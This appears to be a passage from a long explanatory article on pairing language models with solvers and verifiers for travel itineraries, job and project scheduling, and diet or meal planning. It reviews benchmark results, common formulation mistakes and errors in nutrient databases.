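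The other 267 requests are impossible. A third of them name a hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist, a third need a flight that doesn't exist, and a third have a budget at least 8% below the lowest possible cost. The agent has to refuse and give the right reason. GPT-5.6 did so 97% of the time, which leaves eight mistakes. Even if all eight were on budget requests, it recognized 81 of the 89 impossible budgets. Weaker models did much worse, and Qwen3-Next-80B was right on only 23% of all the impossible requests.

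### Uncertain prices and a shared budget

Both benchmarks have fixed prices, but a real hotel may cost more by the time someone books it. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (Dev, Basak and colleagues, 2026) studies a travel assistant whose plans must have at least a 90% chance of staying within budget. The assistant has separate programs for the itinerary, bookings and packing.

A trip can go over budget even when each program does its own job correctly. Suppose a traveller has $2,800 for a trip to Lisbon. The booking program finds flights and a hotel for $2,700, and the itinerary program adds $250 of tours that fit the schedule, bringing the total to $2,950. When Dev and colleagues ran their programs one after another, the plans broke a shared limit in 20.7% of the budgeted requests that had a feasible plan.

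Giving each part its own safety margin usually makes the total budget larger than necessary. Say that flights and a hotel each cost $1,000 on average, and that both prices are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100. Each has a 90% chance of costing at most $1,128. Adding the two limits gives $2,256, which is more than the traveller needs for a 90% chance of covering both, unless the prices always rise and fall together. If the prices were independent, $2,181 would be enough. Busy seasons tend to raise both, so the right figure is in between. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about $2,222.

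Both shortcuts did badly in Dev and colleagues' tests. Adding up separate limits produced a plan for only 30% of requests, compared with 60% when the program calculated one limit for the total. Treating prices as independent was worse, because 92% of the plans released this way had more than a 10% chance of overspending.

Comparing many plans on the same simulated prices can cause a subtler error, because some plans look safe in those simulations only by chance. When the system picked plans using 2,000 simulated sets of prices, 22% were too risky when tested on 100,000 new sets. Testing each plan on fresh simulations before releasing it removed these failures. The system replaced 351 of the 352 risky plans with safer ones and withheld the other.

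Dev and colleagues also tested three recent models on the task, with the same programs available as tools. In one version, a verifier checked each plan and sent any failures back to the model for up to three revisions. The table shows the share of 180 solvable requests that got a valid plan and the share of all released plans that went over budget.

| Model | Valid plan, no verifier | Valid plan, with verifier | Over limit, no verifier | Over limit, with verifier |
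|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 68% | 18% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 65% | 19% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61% | 63% | 30% | 28% |

The verifier made almost no difference because it tested the budget on the same 2,000 simulations that the models had already used through their cost tool. A plan adjusted to pass those simulations passed again. The verifier also didn't check opening hours, overlapping visits or whether the chosen bookings were compatible. Between 8% and 13% of the released plans broke one of these rules, with or without the verifier.

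Most of the budget failures were minor. Of the plans that exceeded the permitted 10% chance of overspending, 96% did so by at most one percentage point, and the median chance was 10.3%. No traveller would notice that difference. A visit to a closed museum is a worse failure, and the verifier could easily have caught it.

A loop that leaves the repairs to code did much better, producing a valid plan for all 180 requests. It ran the programs in order, checked the finished plan on fresh simulations and, if the plan broke a limit, searched for a new combination of the parts that shared that limit. The comparison somewhat favours this loop, because the researchers set the budgets using a planner that searches the same combinations.

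However, no check can correct wrong assumptions about prices. When Dev and colleagues assumed that real prices vary 25% more than their model predicts, only 0.7% of the released plans still had a 90% chance of staying within budget.

### When the rounds run out

If a loop returns only plans that pass the verifier, any plan it returns satisfies every constraint the verifier checks, according to the verifier's data. This is true even if the model is unreliable, because a worse model only makes the loop end without a plan more often.

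But the loop may never produce such a plan. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of passing, five attempts will produce one 83% of the time. More attempts won't help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

Running out of rounds doesn't show that the request is impossible either. A solver could prove that no adequate mix of rice and lentils costs $1.40, but five rejected itineraries prove only that those five were unacceptable. A program can easily recognize some impossible requests with a separate check before the model writes anything. For example, if the cheapest flight and the cheapest room together cost more than the budget, no itinerary can work.

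A system's response when every attempt fails matters as much as the check itself. HiMAP-Travel's algorithm returns its highest-scoring attempt, so a user can't assume that every plan it returns has passed. Dev and colleagues' own system searches for the smallest budget increase, the fewest days to cut or the nearest month that would make the trip possible, instead of returning a plan. It offers a change only after finding a plan that works with that change.

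## Having the model state the problem and a solver find the numbers

In a repair loop, the language model still has to find a plan that works. If it writes a formulation for a solver instead, it only has to describe the problem, but the description must be exact.

### From the request to the answer

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest mix of dry rice and lentils that provides at least 2,000 kcal and 70 g of protein a day, with the same prices and nutrient values as before. The model states the request as an optimization problem, writes it as code, runs a solver and reports the result in words.

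| Step | Correct version | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Rice *r* and lentils *l*, in units of 100 g | Allowing at most one unit of each food |
| Constraints | 360*r* + 350*l* ≥ 2,000; 7*r* + 25*l* ≥ 70; neither amount below zero | Leaving out the protein constraint |
| Objective | Minimize 0.20*r* + 0.40*l* | Minimizing the weight of the food instead of its cost |
| Code | The same formulas in a programming language | Typing 7 instead of 70 |
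| Solver | *r* = 3.89, *l* = 1.71, cost $1.46 | Running out of time |
| Answer in words | 389 g of rice and 171 g of lentils, weighed dry | Giving these as cooked weights |

The solver's proof applies only to the problem as the model stated it. If the model leaves out the protein constraint, the solver returns 556 g of rice and no lentils for $1.11, with a valid proof that no cheaper diet meets the remaining constraints. That diet has only 39 g of protein. It also looks attractively cheap, because removing a constraint cannot raise the minimum cost.

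### Errors in diet formulations

A solver may also report that no plan exists because the problem was formulated badly. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, describe a diet problem that their language model got wrong before they trained it. Its formulation allowed each food only once, which left no feasible diet, although whole-number servings gave an optimal one. In the rice and lentil problem with 100 g packets, the same mistake would allow at most one packet of each, for a total of 710 kcal. The solver would then report that no adequate diet exists, although four packets of rice and two of lentils would be enough.

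The mistake there is in the variables, and such mistakes are common. In *OptiTree*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model formulate a set of industrial problems step by step. Wrongly defined variables accounted for over 70% of the errors on the medium and hard problems.

Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, compared each part of a generated formulation with a reference version. They gave three models four problems, including a diet problem, and tried six prompts on each. GPT-5 captured all the diet constraints with five of the prompts but only 40% with the sixth. Of the other two models, both much smaller, DeepSeek Math 7B missed a fifth of the constraints with four prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B missed a fifth with one. DeepSeek often did so because it left out the rule against negative amounts, and with one of those four prompts it also invented variables.

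Yet all 18 diet formulations led to the correct minimum cost, including the six incomplete ones. The rice and lentil problem shows how this can happen. Leaving out the rule against negative amounts doesn't change the answer there, because the cheapest mix contains positive amounts of both foods. But if the shop also sells oats at $0.50 per 100 g, the same incomplete formulation has no minimum cost. The solver can "buy" minus 100 g of oats, which saves 50 cents, replace the lost nutrients with about 27 cents' worth of rice and lentils, and repeat this forever.

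(Gurobi, the solver in this test, also assumes that amounts can't be negative unless the code says otherwise, which may have repaired some formulations by accident.)

The aircraft landing problem in the same study has a similar weakness. With four of the six prompts, GPT-5 only partly captured the rules on separation between planes, but its solutions were still optimal. The sample data has three planes with preferred landing times of 4, 8 and 14, and no pair has to land more than 4 apart, so all three can land at their preferred times whether or not the formulation includes the separation rules. At a busier airport, the same formulation could schedule two planes too close together.

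Tso and colleagues note that tests of formulations usually check whether the solver's objective value matches a reference. All 18 diet formulations would have passed such a test.

### Three ways to write the code

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters how the model writes the problem down. Their benchmark, CP-SynC-XL, has 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling bus drivers and choosing warehouse locations. For each problem the model writes one program, which has to work on many sets of numbers. There are 4,577 sets across the benchmark.

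The models wrote each program in three ways. In plain Python, they had to design the whole search themselves. With a solver library, they described the variables and constraints in Python and left the search to CP-SAT, a free solver from Google. They also described the problems in MiniZinc, a language for stating such problems, and used the same solver. If a program crashed, ran too slowly or gave output in the wrong format, the model had up to four rounds to fix it, but nobody told it whether its answers were right.

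These are the results for GPT-5.3-Codex with a limit of 256 seconds for each set of numbers.

| Method | Correct | Wrong answer | No answer | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 63.4% | 14.7% | 21.9% | 81.2% |
| Python with a solver library | 70.2% | 8.4% | 21.4% | 89.3% |
| MiniZinc | 52.2% | 4.3% | 43.5% | 92.4% |

The solver library gave the most correct answers and MiniZinc had the highest fidelity, as was also true with the other two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Both methods used the same solver, so Wang and colleagues attribute the gap in correct answers to the models writing MiniZinc less fluently than Python.

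If a reliable verifier checks the answers, the solver library is better than MiniZinc, because a wrong answer then does little more harm than no answer. Without a verifier, MiniZinc would give a user about half as many wrong answers but leave twice as many requests unanswered.

MiniZinc's fidelity may be high partly because it rejects some badly formed models before the solver starts. It also answered fewer of the problems, and those may have been the easier ones to state. Some of plain Python's answers that counted as wrong were feasible plans that weren't optimal, so they could still be useful.

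### How the models misread the problems

Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of wrong answers from the solver-library programs. They took the 12 problems with the most answers that broke the original constraints. In every case they audited, the model had mistranslated the text. They found four kinds of mistake:

- The model dropped one or two constraints from a long description (38%).
- Its output didn't mean what the verifier took it to mean (36%). In a meal planner, this could be a "2" that stands for two servings in the program and 200 g in the checker.
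- It recognized a familiar problem and formulated that one instead (16%).
- It misread a zero or a negative number that had a special meaning in the data (10%).

These percentages count sets of numbers rather than separate mistakes. One bad program can fail on dozens of sets, so the percentages could be quite different with another 12 problems.

One program made the third mistake on the travelling purchaser problem, in which a buyer has to visit enough markets to get everything on a list. It used the template for a tour that visits every stop. The first mistake seems the most likely to affect meal plans, since a long request might mention a nut allergy only once, between the budget and the protein target.

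Matching a problem to a standard one can also help. Liu and colleagues' system searches a tree of standard problems for the closest match and gives the model notes on how to formulate it, which raised accuracy by more than 10% on difficult benchmarks. In an early test, a model matched 69% of the industrial problems to a standard problem. A manual check confirmed the match for a little over 63% of the industrial problems, so about one match in 12 was wrong.

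### Why asking for speed can damage correctness

In a second version of the test, the prompt also asked the models to make the search efficient. For GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of correct answers and the fidelity changed by less than four percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2 got clearly worse. With the solver library, its share of correct answers fell from 43.9% to 36.5% and its fidelity from 83.9% to 67.8%.

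Shortcuts that nobody has proved safe can make the solver miss the best answer. One common shortcut is to tighten the limits on a variable so that the solver has fewer values to consider. In the rice and lentil problem, a limit of 1 kg of rice is safe, because that much rice meets both requirements for $2.00 and no cheaper diet can contain more. A plausible limit of 300 g would exclude the best diet, which has 389 g of rice. The solver would then return a diet that costs $1.65 instead of $1.46 and report it as optimal.

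Wang and colleagues found unverified limits of this kind in 13.5% of the solver-library programs written for speed. GPT-5.3-Codex's programs with such limits were 2.8 points more accurate on average than their ordinary versions, because the limits were usually true. DeepSeek's programs with such limits were 6.7 points less accurate.

Other shortcuts change the search itself. Some plain Python programs switched to an approximate search that can miss the best answer without warning. Two of GPT-5.3-Codex's MiniZinc programs searched for any solution that reached an unproven guess at the optimal value, instead of searching for the best solution. Their accuracy fell by 33 points on average.

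The gains were small. With both plain Python and the solver library, the typical program ran no faster, and 40% to 63% of the cases that both versions solved took longer. CP-SAT already does most of what the models' additions were meant to do. Wang and colleagues recommend having the model state the problem, leaving the search to the solver, and separately checking any shortcut the model writes.

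### The same schedules with and without a solver

Sharma and Sharma ran 300 *SCHEDBench* tasks both with the model writing the schedule directly and with it writing a program for the solver CP-SAT, which found the schedule. A third of the tasks were job shop problems and the rest were project schedules. A verifier checked every schedule against the original data. The gap is how much longer a typical feasible schedule took than the best one known.

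| Model | Feasible, direct | Median gap, direct | Feasible, solver | Median gap, solver | Solver runs with no usable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 18.3% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 36.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 16.7% | 51.7% | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 19.5% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 395.8% | 21.7% | 2.6% | 62.7% |
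| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 22.0% | 24.5% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 74.3% |

Ten of the 13 models produced more feasible schedules with the solver and three produced fewer. Gemini 3 Flash did worse mainly because most of its programs gave no usable output.

Much of the jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in direct scheduling, from one task in 300 to 171, may come from a difference in default reasoning effort. Sharma and Sharma ran the models at their default settings, and the prompt told them to begin with the first line of the schedule and write no reasoning. GPT-5.4's default reasoning effort is "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, so it had to write start times without any working. GPT-5.5's default is "medium", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, which lets it reason privately before it answers. The test can't separate the effect of the newer model from the effect of the reasoning.

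This also affects how to read the gains from the solver, because GPT-5.4's 51-point improvement is over answers it gave without being able to reason first. Claude Opus 4.6's low direct score may have a similar cause. When it could reason at length, it gave feasible answers to 49% of Tso and colleagues' problems, though those were different problems. Still, GPT-5.4 reached 51.7% when it wrote solver code, apparently also without reasoning, which suggests that stating a scheduling problem takes much less reasoning than solving it.

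The solver made little difference to the feasibility of GPT-5.5's schedules, since a drop of 11 tasks in 300 could easily be chance, but it greatly improved their quality. The median gap for GPT-5.5's direct schedules was 36.7%, so a project that could finish in 100 days would take about 137. With the solver, the median schedule matched the best one known. Each median includes only feasible schedules, so the two cover different sets of tasks, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Qwen3.5-27B's direct schedules typically took about five times as long as necessary, which is what one would expect from doing most steps one after another.

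### When the wording is the problem

Misreading the task seems to explain many of GPT-5.5's failures. *SCHEDBench* has a plain version of each task and a reworded version that uses invented names, varies the phrasing and reorders the constraints. Both versions have the same numbers and the same best schedule. The 300 tasks above were reworded versions.

| Type of task | GPT-5.5 direct, plain wording | GPT-5.5 direct, reworded |
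|---|---|---|
| Job shop | 98% | 98% |
| Projects with several ways to do each activity | 89% | 53% |
| Projects with one way to do each activity | 82% | 20% |

The average over the three types is about 90% with plain wording and 57% with the reworded text. GPT-5.5 could therefore find feasible schedules for most of these tasks when it interpreted the text correctly. The solver version started from the same reworded text, which would explain why it did no better.

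Sharma and Sharma also tested the three changes separately. Shuffling the constraints had the clearest effect. It changed the rate of violations by more than random variation would for five of the 13 models. No single change had much effect on GPT-5.5, so its drop seems to come from the combination.

Writing solver code sometimes made results worse on nurse rosters, which are not among the 300 tasks. In one set of 69 rosters, GPT-5.4's share of feasible answers fell from 56.5% to 44.9% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 66.7% to 21.7%. This may be partly because the modelling guide that Sharma and Sharma print with their solver prompt covers machines, projects and timetables but has nothing specific to nurse rosters.

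### A small language for schedules

A model writing general solver code can make many mistakes that have nothing to do with the request, such as calling a function incorrectly or giving a variable the wrong range. Sharma and Sharma's remedy is SDDL, a language with no loops or formulas and only seven kinds of statement. These cover tasks, resources, the order of tasks, machines that do one job at a time, tasks that can't share a time slot, forbidden times and the objective. An ordinary program, the *compiler*, turns each statement into solver code in the same way every time.

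In one of their examples, two batches of parts share a welding station and a grinding station. Northview needs three minutes of welding and then two of grinding. Concord needs four minutes of grinding and then three of welding. Slightly simplified, the Concord part looks like this:

```
task("concord_grind", machine="grinder", duration=4)
task("concord_weld", machine="welder", duration=3)
before("concord_grind", "concord_weld")
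```

The best schedule takes seven minutes. If the model omits the last line, the program still runs, but the solver finds a six-minute schedule in which the welding of Concord starts in minute 3, while the batch is still being ground. As with the missing protein constraint, the omission produces a wrong answer that looks better than the correct one.

Qwen3.5-27B, a model small enough to run on a single powerful computer, did much better with SDDL.

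| Type of task | Direct | General solver code | SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop | 52% | 53% | 96% |
| Projects with several ways to do each activity | 15% | 5% | 53% |
| Projects with one way to do each activity | 4% | 7% | 17% |
| All 300 tasks | 23.7% | 21.7% | 55.3% |

Its overall score nearly matches the 56.7% that Claude Opus 4.6 reached with general solver code. Three other small models also improved, including Devstral Small 2, which scored 1.3% when answering directly, 7.0% with general code and 28.3% with SDDL. Sharma and Sharma didn't test SDDL on the largest models, which make fewer coding errors and so have less to gain from it.

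Qwen improved mostly because more of its attempts produced a schedule. With general code, 62.7% of its attempts gave no usable output, compared with 16.0% with SDDL. Among the attempts that ran, the share that ended in a feasible schedule rose only from 58% to 66%. Sharma and Sharma allowed a single attempt in both cases. Showing the model its error messages and letting it try again might therefore achieve some of the same improvement with general code.

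Unfamiliarity with MiniZinc seems to have caused many failures in Wang and colleagues' test. SDDL is new to every model, but it probably avoids this problem because it is small enough for the prompt to explain in full.

The compiler can reject badly written statements but can't detect missing ones. Sharma and Sharma sampled 40 of the failures with SDDL and identified the cause of 36. In 19 of them, the model had listed every task but had dropped or garbled some of the links that specify which task comes first. One program had all 32 tasks right, including every duration and resource, but lacked two links. In another, the model confused "Waste Removal Planning" with "North Waste Removal Planning", and the program crashed, which is better than running with the wrong link.

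### Checking a formulation against the request

Sharma and Sharma could detect these errors because they had every task in machine-readable form before they turned it into text. Their verifier recomputes each constraint from that data, shares no code with the compiler, and does not rely on the solver's report of success. Someone who types a request into a chatbot has no such data. If the same model writes both the formulation and the verifier, it can make the same mistake in both.

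Comparing two formulations of the same request catches some errors. Jiang and colleagues use this to train their system, OPT-Zero. One model alternates between inventing problems and solving them, without examples from people or other models. Each time, it must state the problem in mathematics and write code for it. A solver solves the mathematical version, the code runs separately, and the training program compares both results with the expected value. The trained model matched systems that had learned from tens of thousands of prepared examples.

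If the two results disagree, at least one version is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the model may have misread the text before writing either version. The comparison also uses the objective value, with a tolerance of 1% during training, so it can miss an omitted constraint that doesn't affect the optimum.

A more sensitive test is to try particular plans on the formulation. Refai and Ahmed did this with 100 random sets of values for each problem, and measured how far the generated constraints differed from the reference ones. A user without a reference can do something similar with a few plans whose verdict is obvious:

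| Plan | Correct verdict | What a different verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 556 g of rice | Reject: 39 g of protein | Missing or wrong protein constraint |
| 280 g of lentils | Reject: 980 kcal | Missing or wrong energy constraint |
| 1,100 g of rice and minus 100 g of lentils | Reject: negative amount | No rule against negative amounts |
| 400 g of rice and 200 g of lentils | Accept | A constraint nobody asked for, such as using each food only once |

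Each bad plan breaks only one rule, except the third, which also falls short on protein, so a careful tester would add more rice to it. This test can find a missing constraint even when current prices would hide it.

The user can also check the constraints by reading them in plain English. Ordinary code should do the translation, because a language model that summarizes its own formulation may describe the constraint it was supposed to write instead of the one it wrote. This is easy with a language like SDDL, where every statement has a fixed meaning and could become a fixed sentence, such as "Grinding of Concord must finish before welding of Concord starts". Checking a diet with three constraints takes a minute. But the project schedules with one way to do each activity have over 300 constraints on average, and few people would read a list that long closely enough to notice two missing links.

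## Meal planners that combine a language model with an optimizer

A model that writes a new formulation for every request can make a new mistake each time. Meal planning is much the same problem for every user, so developers can write and test the formulation once. The language model then supplies only the inputs, such as the calorie target and the foods to consider or avoid.

### Three planners compared

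*Agentic Numeric Optimization for Nutrition Planning* describes a planner called ANO. Users describe themselves in ordinary words, perhaps as a 30-year-old runner who likes Korean food. A language model uses tools to compute the person's dietary targets and find matching ingredients in a food table. It puts the targets and ingredients into a structured specification, and an optimizer calculates how much of each ingredient to include.

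The researchers compared ANO with two other planners on synthetic profiles. The calculator agent is a language model with the same tools as ANO for targets and ingredients, but no optimizer. It sets the portions itself, checks them with a nutrient calculator and revises them. The template planner has the same optimizer as ANO, but uses fixed templates and simple rules instead of a language model. One set of profiles had targets based on Canada's official reference intakes, and the other had targets in the style of MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app.

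| Targets | Planner | Within 10 kcal | Off by more than about 100 kcal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian intakes | ANO | 79.5% | 6.8% |
| Canadian intakes | Calculator agent | 9.0% | 74.8% |
| App style | ANO | 78.0% | 6.8% |
| App style | Calculator agent | 3.1% | 79.7% |

The calculator agent had a tool for the sums, so it probably had trouble finding better portions. Code can easily hit a calorie total by scaling the portions. If a draft has 1,700 kcal and the target is 2,000, it can multiply every portion by 1.18. The results show the value of letting code set the quantities, though something much simpler than an optimizer might have done as well on calories. An optimizer is needed when larger portions would push something else, such as sodium, over its limit, but the abstract gives figures only for calories.

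The template planner was more accurate than ANO on several measures. Both use the same optimizer, so the difference must come from the optimizer's inputs. If the model retrieves mostly salad, white fish and berries for someone who needs 3,000 kcal, no optimizer can reach the target with sensible portions.

The calculator agent's meals were more palatable than ANO's, and ANO was "competitive" at matching the requested cuisine. The abstract omits who or what judged palatability, which language model the planners used and how many profiles there were.

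### Letting the model choose the portions

*ShanLiangRen* has the language model set the portions in a draft-and-repair loop. GPT-5.4 proposes several daily plans from a filtered set of recipes, code computes their nutrients from Chinese food tables, and GPT-5.4 then revises the plans.

In a test with 300 requests, a planner that combined a language model with an optimizer met 78.9% of the nutrient goals, compared with 60.4% for GPT-5.4 alone. Missing portion sizes may explain about half of that gap. About 14% of GPT-5.4's plans left out details such as portion sizes, so some of their goals couldn't be checked. If all the goals in those plans were counted as missed, GPT-5.4 met about 70% of the goals in its complete plans.

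*MetaPlate* (2026), a tool for preventing high blood sugar, uses an optimizer to set macronutrient targets and a language model to suggest meals that fit them. GPT-5.4 was among the models with larger nutrient errors, and the much smaller Gemma 4 26B gave the best balance of accuracy and effect on blood sugar.

A Brazilian planner in *Model card, AI-use disclosure, and reproducibility plan* gives the model less freedom. The model picks a small, medium or large portion of each food, and code fills in the grams and computes the nutrients. This prevents invented nutrient figures, but the model still has to find a combination that meets the target. Six foods in three sizes give only 729 combinations, which a program could check instantly.

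### Why an optimized menu can miss its target

NutriSteppe-AI, a chatbot from Kazakhstan, does all its calculations outside the language model (Salkhanova, Nabigazinova and colleagues, *NutriSteppe-AI*, 2026). GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, turns a request into fields such as age, weight and foods to exclude. Ordinary code then computes the energy target, and a linear program assembles the menu. The language model explains the result, using only numbers that the code has supplied.

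Salkhanova and colleagues tested the system on 10,000 simulated users. It satisfied every constraint for 96.8% of them, yet the menus missed their energy targets by 11.6% on average. The average misses were 18.9% for protein, 16.3% for fat and 20.9% for carbohydrate. (The confidence intervals printed with these errors are about ten times too wide for 10,000 menus. They fit a sample of about 100.)

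A menu can satisfy every constraint and still miss the energy target because the target isn't one of the constraints. The program minimizes

λ₁ × energy miss + λ₂ × (1 − average food score) + λ₃ × cost,

where the three λs are weights and the food score is the developers' own measure of healthiness. If a menu with too little energy is cheap or healthy enough, it can beat one that hits the target.

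The rice and lentil problem shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose 70 g of protein is still a hard constraint, but 2,000 kcal is now a soft target, and the program minimizes the cost of the food plus a penalty for each kilocalorie missed. With a penalty of 0.04 cents, the best plan is still 389 g of rice and 171 g of lentils, which has 2,000 kcal. With a penalty of 0.03 cents, it is 280 g of lentils and no rice, which has 980 kcal. The best plan changes at 0.0336 cents, the price of a kilocalorie in the optimality certificate. Below that, paying the penalty is cheaper than buying the food.

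The paper doesn't give the values of NutriSteppe-AI's weights. NutriSteppe-AI also limits protein, fat and carbohydrate to ranges, so a menu can be within the limits and still miss its targets. For example, if carbohydrate may supply 45% to 65% of the energy and the target is 55%, a menu at 45% is within the limits but misses the target by 18%. If the dishes have fixed serving sizes, there may also be no combination that comes closer.

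NutriSteppe-AI's 11.6% miss on energy is hardly better than that of ChatGPT-5's diabetes plans, which fell 10% to 13% short. But NutriSteppe-AI reports the planned energy calculated from its food table, so the user can see the miss. The developers could also reduce the miss by giving energy more weight or by requiring the total to be within 5% of the target. The 5% requirement would leave more requests with no solution. When no solution exists, the system already relaxes some constraints, as it did for the other 3.2% of users, and tells the user.

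### Planning around food prices

*FinNutriAgent (FNA)* (Syed, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2026) applies the diet problem to a household whose weekly food budget is what remains after rent and other fixed expenses. The system tracks supermarket prices in Saudi Arabia and looks for nutritionally similar foods when a price changes by more than 10%. For example, if chicken becomes more expensive, the system might replace it with lentils or sardines.

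These are the results for a household of four, in simulations.

| Method | Weekly cost (riyals) | Nutrient adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | 480 | 85% |
| The household's own planning | 455 | 88% |
| Cheapest plan, no response to prices | 440 | 92% |
| FinNutriAgent | 415 | 97% |

*FinAgent* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, reports spreads of 12 and 14 riyals around the last two costs, so the 25-riyal lead is noticeable but not large.

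In the price tests, adapting to price changes saved little. When rice became 30% more expensive, the fixed menu went from 480 to 510 riyals and FinNutriAgent's plan from 415 to 445, the same increase. When chicken rose by 20%, the fixed menu went up by 15 riyals and FinNutriAgent's plan by 10. Most of FinNutriAgent's advantage in these tests existed before any price changed. However, Syed and colleagues report that spending during inflation rose by 9% when they removed the price monitor.

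The adequacy figures are puzzling because the program treats the nutrient needs as hard constraints. Any plan it returns should meet all of them, so either the software relaxes them or the score measures something else.

The printed formula also has a mistake that a solver can't detect. It requires the shopping list to meet each family member's needs separately, instead of the family's total needs. Four people who need 2,000 kcal each could then share a basket with 2,000 kcal in total. The software presumably adds the needs up, since 415 riyals (about $110) is a lot for one person's cheapest diet.

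### Errors in the food table

Even official food tables have gaps. Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, cite an evaluation which found that a standard USDA table lacks some values for each of 40 essential nutrients and was, on average, about 70% complete within each food group. They also cite impossible entries in a Spanish table, which list more than 100 g of fatty acids per 100 g of food.

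Missing nutrient values can do more harm in an optimizer than in a table that people read. If software stores a missing sodium value as zero, a planner with a sodium limit treats that food as sodium-free and may use a lot of it, much as Dantzig's program did with vinegar.

Language models can fill in missing nutrient values, but not very accurately by themselves. Izzard and colleagues asked a model for each value repeatedly and took the median. On 30 ingredients, the typical error in the nutrient ratios was 31.9%. They then added rules, such as that the parts of a nutrient must add up to its total, and had the system search the web when a record broke a rule badly. This cut the error to 10.1%, for about $1 per ingredient. Searching mattered because models asked to fix a contradiction tended to make the numbers consistent without making them more accurate.

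Language models helped produce OpenNutrition, the food table that ANO uses. Its developer, joshdickson, says in *Show HN* that everyday foods are tied to official sources where possible, with estimated values for vitamins and minerals. If the ANO researchers measured calories with the same table, "within 10 kcal" describes the plan's calories according to the table, and the actual food could still be far from the target.

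The choice of nutrient database matters even more than errors in single entries. *Nutrition Data Infrastructure for the AI Era* (Liao and Li, 2026) cites a review in which nutrient estimates for the same diet varied by 20% to 45% depending on the database.

### Matching foods to entries

A planner may also look up the wrong food. Liao and Li built a system that matches foods to records and tested it on 1,000 written meal descriptions containing 3,597 foods. Its first choice was the right record for 87.2% of the foods. If each match were independent, the system would get all six foods right in a six-food day 44% of the time.

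Many of these errors are harmless, because the table has near-duplicates that differ only in packaging or where the food was sold. Counting records with matching energy and macronutrients as correct raises the figure to 91.1%. Other errors matter more, because two cuts of meat can differ by a few tens of kilocalories per 100 g, as Coburn and colleagues point out. A difference of 30 kcal per 100 g would put a 200 g portion off by 60 kcal, six times the margin in ANO's strictest test.

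The instructions for matching an ingredient to a database entry can also cause errors. *Improving Personalized Meal Planning with Large Language Models* (2025) asks GPT-4o which entry "best complements" an ingredient, considering flavour and culinary traditions. A model that took this literally would look for foods that go well together, and could match tomatoes to basil.

A planner like ANO partly avoids the problem by choosing foods directly from the table. The user then has to match those foods to products in the shop, where the yoghurt on sale may have twice the fat of the one in the plan.

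### Getting people to eat the plan

No test of these planners has measured what people ate. Syed and colleagues' case study covers four simulated weeks, and Salkhanova and colleagues had no human participants.

Ordinary serving errors would undo much of an optimizer's precision. Suppose a plan has six foods that supply about 333 kcal each, and the cook serves them by eye, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 20%. Even if the plan and the food table are exactly right, the day's total will be within 10 kcal of the 2,000 kcal target only about 5% of the time, and within 100 kcal about 46% of the time. It would hardly matter whether a plan missed the target by 10 kcal or 50, but the difference between ANO and the calculator agent would still matter, because large misses in the plan add to the serving errors.

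People may also reject the plan. When chicken became more expensive in the Saudi case study, the system replaced a quarter of the portions with lentils and sardines. A family that cooks chicken anyway doesn't save the money, and its nutrient totals no longer match the plan.

An optimizer that sets each ingredient separately isn't constrained to keep a recipe's proportions. It might add 90 g of peanut butter to a rice dish because the plan is short of fat. A language model that chooses portions tends to stay closer to ordinary dishes, which would explain why the calculator agent's meals were more palatable and less accurate.

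NutriSteppe-AI allows only suitable kinds of dish at each meal, so breakfast has no soup, and it limits how often a dish can recur. These rules leave fewer possible combinations, so the plans may meet their numeric targets less closely. Users can swap a dish for a similar one.

Accuracy and palatability probably conflict less than the ANO results suggest. Aguilera Moreno's whole-serving plans came very close to their targets when the choice among 25 foods was unrestricted. A table with thousands of foods must contain many pleasant menus that are nearly exact. The harder part is specifying for the optimizer which menus are pleasant.

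One possible remedy is to start from a meal someone already eats and change as little as possible. *From Prediction to Intervention* (2026) does this to design meals that should raise blood sugar less. Its agent first changes only the food amounts, and substitutes ingredients only if that isn't enough. The same approach could work for calories. A language model would propose a normal dinner, and an optimizer would make the smallest changes that meet the calorie target.

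### What the language model adds

A language model can work from a sentence, whereas a template planner needs its inputs in a fixed form, but it is less clear how much this improves the plans. A form with eight or nine fields could collect everything the user provides in Salkhanova and colleagues' worked example, in which a 45-year-old man gives his height, weight and activity level, says he wants to lose weight, and asks for an affordable menu without fish.

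The model could also misread the sentence, and none of the paper's main validation measures tests for this. NutriSteppe-AI had no allergen violations in 10,000 simulations, but that result covers only the allergies passed to the optimizer, not any the model misses in a message.

A language model is more useful for vague wishes, such as "something like my grandmother's cooking", because a form has no field for them. Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) tested this with trip planning in *LAPPI*. GPT-4 suggested sights, scored each from 0 to 10 for how well it suited the traveller, and estimated how long a visit would take. Google Maps supplied the travel times, and a solver chose the route. For meals, the model could score dishes in the same way, and the optimizer could maximize the total score within the calorie and cost limits.

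Twelve people planned trips both with this system and with ordinary tools, including Google Maps and ChatGPT. They found the system more efficient and easier to use, though no more enjoyable. The comparison doesn't show how much GPT-4 and the solver each contributed, since the ordinary tools had no solver that took the travellers' preferences into account. The routes also depend on GPT-4's guesses about how long each visit will take, so a day planned as optimal may run late if a museum takes two hours instead of one.

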